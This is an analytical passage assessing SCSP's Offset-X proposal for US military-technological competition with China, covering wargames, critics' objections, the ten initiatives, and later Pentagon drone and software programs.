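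SCSP's 2025 sequel, by Lyons and colleagues, describes the opposite outcome, a fictional 2027 war that the United States loses. An imagined post-mortem lists five causes: too little investment in fast-improving technology, too little experimentation, no shared concept for fighting as a joint force, slow responses to Chinese coercion before the war, and poorly equipped allies. When troops in the scenario report a software fault, engineers take weeks to plan, test and approve the repair, and by then the enemy has changed tactics.

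CSIS repeated its game, so analysts could change an assumption and see how much the result depended on it. They found that a successful defense required Taiwan to resist and American forces to join at once, use bases in Japan, and have plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles, which they usually used up within the first week. The games still relied on the designers' judgments and on public data, so "most of 24" is not a probability. A single story can help planners see how several weaknesses might combine. But Lyons and colleagues chose the ending, and they attributed the defeat to problems that SCSP's reforms are meant to fix, so the scenario illustrates the argument for Offset-X without adding evidence for it.

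The CSIS results also complicate that argument, because the missile that contributed so much to them was already in production. Buying more of an existing weapon might help as much as inventing a new one.

### Five strengths that are hard to copy

SCSP believes that China could copy American machines and still not use them as well as Americans do. Even if China stole a drone design, for example, it would need years to develop the habit of letting sergeants experiment with the drone. The report names five American strengths that are hard to copy in this way.

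**Joint combat experience.** American land, air and naval forces learned to work together through twenty years in Iraq and Afghanistan and demanding exercises at home. SCSP judges that the PLA lacks the experience, trust and communication between services to do the same. This is in tension with the report's first premise, because system destruction warfare requires coordinated attacks on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. Firing missiles at a runway takes much less coordination than landing an army, which partly resolves the tension. By 2025 Lyons and colleagues were also warning that the American lessons from Iraq and Afghanistan were "quickly losing relevance".

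Junior leaders in American units are supposed to act on their commander's intent when they lose contact with headquarters, while the PLA's rigid structure discourages initiative. But Hasik, who taught at the National Defense University, wrote in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that the Army had praised this style of command since the 1980s but often failed to practice it.

**Expeditionary logistics.** The US military is one of the few that can sustain operations on the other side of the world. SCSP's large caveat is that US forces have moved supplies between continents without serious opposition since the Second World War, often on contractors' ships and aircraft. In a war, China would attack ports, digital systems and transport, possibly in the United States itself, and the PLA would be fighting close to home.

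China has one formal ally, North Korea. At the Project for Media and National Security briefing, Lynch said that America's partners bring legitimacy, extra forces, more directions of attack and, above all, access to bases. The moderator said "there's no Poland next to Taiwan", meaning no friendly neighbor through which to send help. SCSP concedes that some allies might stay out of a war with China or keep US forces off their territory, and it urges Washington to find out in peacetime which ones. In the 2027 scenario, several Southeast Asian partners deny or delay access.

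Events in 2025 and 2026 support both the claim and the caveat. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal test for Japanese forces to fight alongside an ally. Australia's defense industry minister, Pat Conroy, was more guarded in July 2025, saying that the government of the day would decide whether to send troops and would not commit them in advance. The United States was meanwhile putting tariffs on its allies, and in January 2026 President Trump threatened eight European countries with more over Greenland. When the United States attacked Iran, Spain refused to let it use the bases at Rota and Morón for the strikes. America's network of allies is still far larger than China's, but in a conflict over Taiwan its size matters less than the decisions of a few allies, most of all Japan.

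**A democratic society.** SCSP argues that free societies foster innovation, and that the United States has a professional and apolitical military. The PLA, by contrast, has a history of corruption and of "coup-proofing", or organizing an army so that it cannot threaten the country's rulers. Such armies tend to promote the loyal over the competent, and the Chinese purges fit this pattern. The claim about the American military has become harder to defend, because Trump dismissed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the Navy in February 2025 without explaining why in any detail.

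James Holmes of the Naval War College, writing for 19FortyFive, accepted that openness is an advantage but asked what "concrete military deliverable" it produces. He observed that earlier offsets set one technology against another, with fairly predictable effects, while social and political advantages are vaguer and harder to harness. This is a fair criticism of the whole list. SCSP makes a good case that China would find these strengths hard to copy, but a weaker case that the strengths would decide a war at sea.

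### Whether technology brings superiority

The Stimson Center, a think tank that generally favors a more restrained foreign policy, criticized Offset-X in a series modeled on a CIA unit set up to challenge assumptions. It called the pursuit of technological superiority "quixotic" and gave three reasons.

The historical objection is that nobody ever tested the first two offsets against the Soviet Union, the opponent they were meant for, because it did not invade Western Europe. The 1991 victory over Iraq proves little, since American troops were also much better trained and led. This undercuts SCSP's remark about the offsets' "great results". Nazi Germany lost to larger forces despite its lead in tanks, jet aircraft and missiles, but this is weaker evidence against relying on a technological lead, because the Allies were ahead in other fields, including codebreaking and the atomic bomb.

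Stimson's second reason is that technology now spreads more easily. Governments developed nuclear weapons and stealth aircraft in secret programs and could keep others from getting them for years. Companies now develop much of the important technology for ordinary customers, and anyone can adapt it. Ukrainian soldiers, for instance, printed plastic fins for grenades that they dropped from commercial drones. An American lead in such technology would be brief and expensive to maintain.

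Finally, swarms of cheap machines make quantity more important, which reduces the value of having better ones. This is less of an objection to Offset-X than Stimson suggests, because SCSP also wants large numbers of cheap machines. But it then matters who can build more of them, and China dominates the commercial drone market.

Hasik had made a related case against the Third Offset four years before SCSP's report. Chinese companies could draw on the same commercial advances in AI as American ones, so a lasting American edge was doubtful. Worse, a successful offset might help China. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, it made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, and gave Germany some hope of catching up. Smart weapons that are good at finding concentrated forces could have a similar effect, because the United States depends on big ports, air bases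 and aircraft carriers to fight across an ocean.

Hasik's alternative was to blockade China's sea trade from beyond the reach of most Chinese missiles. The blockade would aim for a stalemate and a return to something like the prewar situation, and it would need no new inventions. But blockades work slowly, so if China took Taiwan within weeks, the United States would have to hope that economic pressure could make China leave.

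SCSP has responded to the charge that superiority is unattainable by saying that it expects any advantage to be temporary, and Lynch told reporters that the plan did not require dominance in AI. These replies answer much of the criticism from Stimson and Hasik, but they are hard to reconcile with the lasting superiority that the report promises. The sequel has the same problem. Lyons and colleagues call supremacy "presently unrealistic" and reject a strategy of overmatch, meaning enough strength to overpower any single opponent, but they then offer a warfighting concept meant to "maintain U.S. warfighting overmatch".

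The two sides are closer on what gives AI its military value. Stimson argues that the value of a general technology like AI depends more on how organizations use it than on who has it, and SCSP's five strengths are also a claim about how organizations use technology. They disagree over whether American organizations will use AI better, and neither side offers a test.

### Whether superiority deters

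SCSP writes that the United States must restore confidence in its ability to deter China, but says little about how superiority would deter it. To be deterred, Chinese leaders would have to know about the new capabilities, which limits the value of secret ones. They would also have to believe the capabilities would work in war and that an American president would use them despite the risk of nuclear escalation. Better technology helps meet the first two conditions but does little for the third.

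Beijing can wait if it expects an American lead to fade, but if it sees a new American capability a few years away, it may be tempted to attack before that capability arrives. SCSP does not discuss either possibility. Hasik noted that faster decisions in battle could also make a crisis less stable by making a surprise attack more likely to succeed.

SCSP's own account also suggests a limit to what superiority can prevent. It describes years of Chinese cyberattacks, theft and pressure on neighbors, much of it while the United States was clearly the stronger power. In 2025 Lyons and colleagues proposed "dynamic deterrence" in response, which would keep large numbers of cheap autonomous vehicles on constant patrol near Chinese forces and use cyber operations more aggressively. They admit that operating so close raises the risk of miscalculation and judge the benefits worth it, but they estimate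 neither the risk nor the benefits.

How Beijing would interpret an American offset is therefore important, but Offset-X was a think tank's proposal, so Beijing had no official policy to respond to. Its reaction to the Third Offset is better documented. Elsa Kania, in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), found that Chinese strategists had studied that effort closely and that it influenced the PLA's early thinking about military AI. CSET likewise describes the PLA as treating the United States as both a "strong enemy" and a role model in AI. This history does not show what China thinks of Offset-X, but it suggests that a publicly announced offset can both deter a rival and spur it to imitate the offset.

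## Offset-X: the ten recommendations and what became of them

The ten initiatives of Offset-X cover how American troops fight, what the Pentagon buys and how it plans. Most set a direction and leave the choice of equipment to later experiments.

| Initiative | What SCSP asks of the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| Distributed, network-based operations | Fight in small, connected units that can carry on when they lose contact with headquarters. |
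| Human-machine collaboration and teaming | Lead the world's militaries in both. |
| Software advantage | Write, approve and update software and AI models faster than any opponent. |
| Resilience | Build backups into sensors, communications, weapons and supply, and buy cheap platforms in very large numbers. |
| Adversary censorship | In a war, help Chinese citizens get around censorship, so that Beijing has to worry about security at home. |
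| Adversary command systems | Prepare to disrupt the PLA's command and communications, and protect American ones. |
| War planning | Check each war plan against what industry can produce, and add alternatives that use new technology. |
| Allies and partners | Share more intelligence and technology, and build common sensor and command networks. |
| Public-private partnership | Work toward specific goals with industry, universities, investors and civil society. |
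| Counter-autonomy | Find ways to deceive, degrade or destroy an opponent's AI-enabled and autonomous systems. |

### Small units on a network

Distributed operations are the panel's main answer to China's system destruction warfare. For example, forty Marines might be stationed on a Philippine island with a radar, a few drones and some anti-ship missiles. While the network works, they fire at ships that other units have spotted and share their own radar data. If a missile destroys their headquarters, they keep fighting with their own sensors and their commander's last instructions. The PLA would have to find and defeat dozens of such groups one by one.

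SCSP wants selected units to have their own transport, supplies and weapons, including some that can destroy ships and aircraft. These units would also need intelligence and AI decision aids that still work without contact with headquarters, and ways to evade or destroy enemy sensors.

The panel concedes that a hierarchy offers clearer command and more efficiency, but argues that networks adapt faster. Its evidence is Ukraine's early defense against Russia, for which it cites a technology newsletter and a newspaper report on the killing of Russian generals. This is weak support for reorganizing a military. The panel also says little about two practical problems. Marines who use the network are easier to find because radio messages can reveal a unit's position, and dozens of scattered positions are harder to supply than one large base. SCSP lists "stealth logistics" as a requirement but doesn't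 explain how it would work.

### Collaboration and teaming

Human-machine collaboration (HMC) concerns thinking, and human-machine teaming (HMT) concerns physical missions. On the same island, an example of HMC might be software that compares thousands of radar tracks with shipping records and flags three vessels that could be landing ships, which a lieutenant then examines to decide which to report. It would be HMT if the lieutenant then sent six uncrewed boats to draw the ships' fire and transmit pictures while the Marines stayed under cover. Many systems would combine the two, for example by having software suggest routes for the boats.

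SCSP reasons that machines are better at processing huge volumes of data and at precise or repetitive work, while people are better at intuition, context and creative exploration. This division changes as AI improves, and some of these human strengths look less secure now than they did in 2022.

Teaming could also reduce the number of people needed per machine. One operator might direct a swarm of dozens of drones, whereas a large ship needs a crew of hundreds. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tried this in its OFFSET program, which held its last field experiment in 2021.

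This is the only one of the ten initiatives with deadlines:

- **2025:** The Pentagon's offices for rapid development bring the first teaming systems to "initial operating capability", the point at which a first unit can use them.
- **2027:** DARPA's advanced collaboration tools are ready for the field.
- **2030:** The armed forces fully integrate HMC and HMT into daily operations, from small units up to the highest commands.

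The last goal is the hardest to check because the panel does not define full integration. It does propose a scorecard to track each service's progress. It also wants every combatant command (the headquarters responsible for a region or a function such as transport) to run a training program that uses both.

### Five steps to better software

Suppose an enemy changes its jamming and American drones can no longer navigate. If engineers can send out a fix overnight, the drones fly again the next day. SCSP recommends five steps toward updates that fast:

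1. Finish a common system of cloud computing, data stores, networks and development tools.
2. Create military careers for software developers, data scientists and AI engineers.
3. Let combat units experiment with software for their own equipment, and develop and deploy it.
4. Speed up the "authorization to operate", the security approval that software needs before it can run on military networks.
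5. Measure how fast software arrives, how secure it is and whether it helps the people who use it.

Based on its interviews with service members and technologists, the panel calls the approval process one of the worst bottlenecks. But the third and fourth steps also carry a risk, because having more units write code and officials approve it faster gives mistakes and intruders more ways into American networks, which are a main target in China's doctrine. The panel proposes building security checks into development from the start, as good commercial teams do.

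### War plans and factories

American commanders normally write war plans around the forces and weapons that already exist. Suppose a plan needs 400 anti-ship missiles and the stockpile holds 450. That is enough for the war as planned, but if the war lasts longer than expected, the outcome may depend on whether the factory can deliver 40 more missiles or 400, which the plan doesn't cover.

SCSP proposed that the undersecretary of defense for acquisition add an assessment of the relevant industries to every war plan. For the most important contingencies, commanders would also write "branch plans", alternatives built on new technology, so that developers would know what to work on. This is one of the cheaper initiatives, since it starts with changes to two guidance documents. Commanders might count on weapons that never arrive, but the panel limits that danger by keeping the existing plans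 alongside the new ones. War plans are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the Pentagon has adopted the idea.

### Counter-autonomy

As China adopts more AI systems, the United States will need ways to counter them. One is to feed them false data. If Chinese targeting software mistakes decoys for destroyers a few times, officers may start checking every result by hand, and the software would no longer save them time. American forces could also degrade the systems' performance or destroy them.

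SCSP wants the United States to find ways into Chinese AI systems before any war and use them to observe China's territory and decisions from within. If Beijing discovered such an intrusion, it could not easily tell whether the Americans were spying or preparing an attack.

### The risk of escalation

The two initiatives against Chinese censorship and command systems have a more serious version of the same problem. SCSP suggests that during an attack on Taiwan, AI-enabled messages could overwhelm automatic censors and force the government to rely on human ones, which would leave Beijing less attention for the war. The panel calls authoritarian regimes "brittle" but cites no evidence for this. It also cites no evidence that Chinese citizens with better information would turn against a war, and some might support it more strongly.

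The panel writes elsewhere that in China "regime security overrides national security". If so, the censorship plan threatens what Chinese leaders would risk the most to protect. The panel warns about nuclear weapons but does not discuss escalation when it argues for these two initiatives.

SCSP's phrase "disrupt or cripple" covers attacks on command systems that differ widely in risk. Jamming the radios of a landing force in the Taiwan Strait is an ordinary part of war, and the PLA plans to do the same to American forces. Crippling China's national command is much more dangerous, especially if some of the same networks serve its nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile, for instance, can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Leaders who lose contact with their forces may fear that a nuclear attack is coming, and may be unable to order a ceasefire. A safer version of the initiative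 would list the systems American forces should not attack.

### Autonomous weapons

In a separate box, SCSP states that Offset-X contains no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. It adds that any military use of new technology should follow the laws of war, and points to the Pentagon's existing rules. Those rules do not ban such weapons, but they require senior officials to review most of them and commanders to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

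The statement is accurate, but the panel's other proposals bear directly on the subject. The panel wants massed machines to overwhelm defenses, and it expects autonomous systems under human supervision to be essential as the time for decisions shrinks. Suppose fifty armed drones are approaching a fleet when the PLA jams their link to the operator. They can turn back, which makes the swarm easy to defeat; attack only the ships the operator has already chosen; or pick new targets themselves, which makes them autonomous weapons. Since the panel expects China to attack American communications at the start of a war, the designers of any swarm would have to decide early what the drones should do when they lose the link.

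SCSP was less cautious three years later. Lyons and colleagues foresee a "largely automated warfighting system" and a shift from war fought with machines to war between machines. They argue that no commander could direct a million drones without AI. It is just as hard to see how people could approve each attack by those drones.

### SCSP's own assessment

In the letter that opens the 2025 sequel, Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari write that events have "validated" four of the ideas: distributed operations, autonomy, software and resilience. An annex reviews the Pentagon's progress on only three of the ten initiatives, those on distributed operations, teaming and software.

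Lyons and colleagues find progress on distributed operations "too slow and uneven". Each service has its own concept for spreading out its forces, and the Air Force received more than $500 million for its version in fiscal 2025. But many of the Army's new systems will not have their full effect until the 2030s.

On teaming, they describe how AI let the headquarters of the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps find and engage targets with roughly 1% of the usual staff, but they add that such advanced uses remained "largely confined to isolated units". That judgment was soon out of date for targeting, since American forces used Maven in the opening strikes on Iran five months later.

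The annex counts 82 programs that joined the Software Acquisition Pathway between its creation in 2020 and March 2025. The pathway lets small teams of developers, testers and users release software in frequent steps. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made it the preferred route for all software in weapon systems. Lyons and colleagues do not say how many programs could have used it, so the count does not show what share did. They also list a "lethargic cybersecurity approval process" among the remaining barriers, which the fourth software step was supposed to fix.

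### What the auditors found

The annex also criticizes CJADC2, the Pentagon's joint command and control effort to link sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services, for lacking a central framework with measurable goals. This criticism comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, so the annex is not independent confirmation of the GAO's assessment.

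According to GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), the services were working largely in isolation six years into the effort, and working this way would probably deliver results much more slowly, "if at all". Overly strict classification kept commanders from sharing data, and the officials GAO interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. GAO made three recommendations and still listed all of them as open in July 2026.

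The Army has made progress on its part of the problem. By fiscal 2026 it had given three divisions and part of a fourth an interim network, built largely from commercial equipment, that lets command posts move more often. It hopes to bring a more advanced network to 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, two years after the panel's date for full integration. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) found that the Army had no detailed schedule showing which units would get it when, and no estimate of its lifetime cost. Army testers judged the network's communications resilient in early 2026, but they had not fully stressed them. They left simulated jamming and outages, the conditions that matter most against the PLA, as a focus for later tests.

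Large weapons programs remain slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average time to deliver a major system at more than 12 years, up from the year before. The Pentagon has a faster route that should take five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology. These figures are of little use for judging small drones, which the Pentagon can buy much faster.

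### Replicator and its successors

The Replicator program came closest to the panel's call for large numbers of attritable machines. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks launched it in August 2023, and U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) gave its goal as "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems by August 2025. The Pentagon planned to spend $1 billion on it in the first two years (Robertson, *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator*, 2024).

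Replicator missed its target. The exact number delivered is classified, but officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) put it in the hundreds. T.S. Allen, who had directed the program's first phase, said thousands more systems were on contract when he left that summer. In Maher's *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (2025), he said the program had been on track at that point.

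Responsible Statecraft relayed a Wall Street Journal account of what went wrong. Some systems were unreliable, or too expensive or slow to build in quantity. Others were unfinished when officials chose them, and a few existed only as concepts. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. That last problem matters most for Offset-X, because drones can't operate as a swarm without such software.

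Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys technology. In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to the newspaper that Replicator's projects had moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group under Special Operations Command. The group focuses on larger attack drones, according to the Royal Australian Air Force's *‘It’s alive’*, while a separate effort, Drone Dominance, handles smaller ones.

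The plans have since grown much larger. In December 2025 the Army announced a $1 billion plan to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years, averaging about $3,000 each. It expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. In October 2026 Hegseth spoke of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year" and millions later, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026). That is well above the Army's forecast for 2026, though Hegseth was speaking about the whole department and may have been counting orders rather than deliveries.

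For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon has asked Congress for $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance. Oliverio gives the breakdown:

| Purpose | Request, in billions |
|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed systems | $16.9 |
| Countering an opponent's uncrewed systems | $14.4 |
| Moving supplies under attack | $13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | $4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | $4.3 |

Several of these lines match the panel's priorities, including supply under attack and part of counter-autonomy. Hegseth also wants about $50 billion more through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, though it is unclear whether all of that would go to drones. Both sums are requests, and Congress may approve less. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the reconciliation money the department might have to give up some "exquisite" weapons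 to afford cheap autonomous ones, according to Freedberg's *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026). The panel had urged this trade in 2022.

### Uncrewed jets

The U.S. Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly with crewed fighters, are the clearest large example of teaming. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded contracts to develop and produce the first generation, with autonomy software from six competing suppliers. General Atomics and Anduril will build the aircraft (Scanlon, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). Anduril's Ohio factory finished its first one on 27 July (Stassis, *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*, 2026). By September the Air Force was planning for at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative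 Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

These jets came too late for the 2025 deadline. The Pentagon could claim to have met it with Replicator's hundreds of drones, since the panel never said how many systems it wanted or what they should do. But the panel hoped people and machines would fight as a team, and most of Replicator's drones probably fell short of that, given the missing control software.

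### Influence on law and policy

SCSP wanted Offset-X to frame the next National Defense Authorization Act, but the timing made that unlikely. The House had passed its version of the fiscal 2023 act in July 2022, three months before the report came out, and Congress approved the final text in December. The fiscal 2024 act was a more realistic target.

Later policy resembles Offset-X in many places, but that is weak evidence of influence because the Pentagon already held many of the ideas. The Marine Corps had begun to reorganize into small, dispersed units in 2020. The joint command effort dates from 2019, and in 2020 the Army and Air Force were already adding "combined" to its name to make it multinational. The Defense Innovation Board called for faster software in 2019, and the Defense Science Board published a study of counter-autonomy in 2020. Air Force officials were discussing uncrewed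 wingmen before the report appeared. SCSP cites several of these efforts in its footnotes, so in those cases at least some of the influence ran from the Pentagon to the panel.

The initiatives on war planning and censorship would be better tests because they are more distinctive. If the Pentagon changed its planning instruction to require an industrial assessment for every war plan, for example, the panel could fairly claim some credit. But the 2025 annex covers neither initiative, and Lyons and colleagues do not attribute any law or program to Offset-X in the three themes they do review. A congressional aide may still have drawn on the report without citing it.

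In 2022 SCSP assigned most of the work to existing offices, but in 2025 it proposed new organizations: a Digital Command to replace Cyber Command, a Digital Warfare Corps to staff it, and a joint command for innovation. It also wants at least 1% of the defense budget to go to an innovation fund controlled by the secretary. At the launch of the 2025 proposals, which Waterman covered in *Pentagon Needs a Digital Command as Part of New Approach* (2025), James Ryseff, a lead author, complained that people still discuss sensors, AI and autonomy "in silos".
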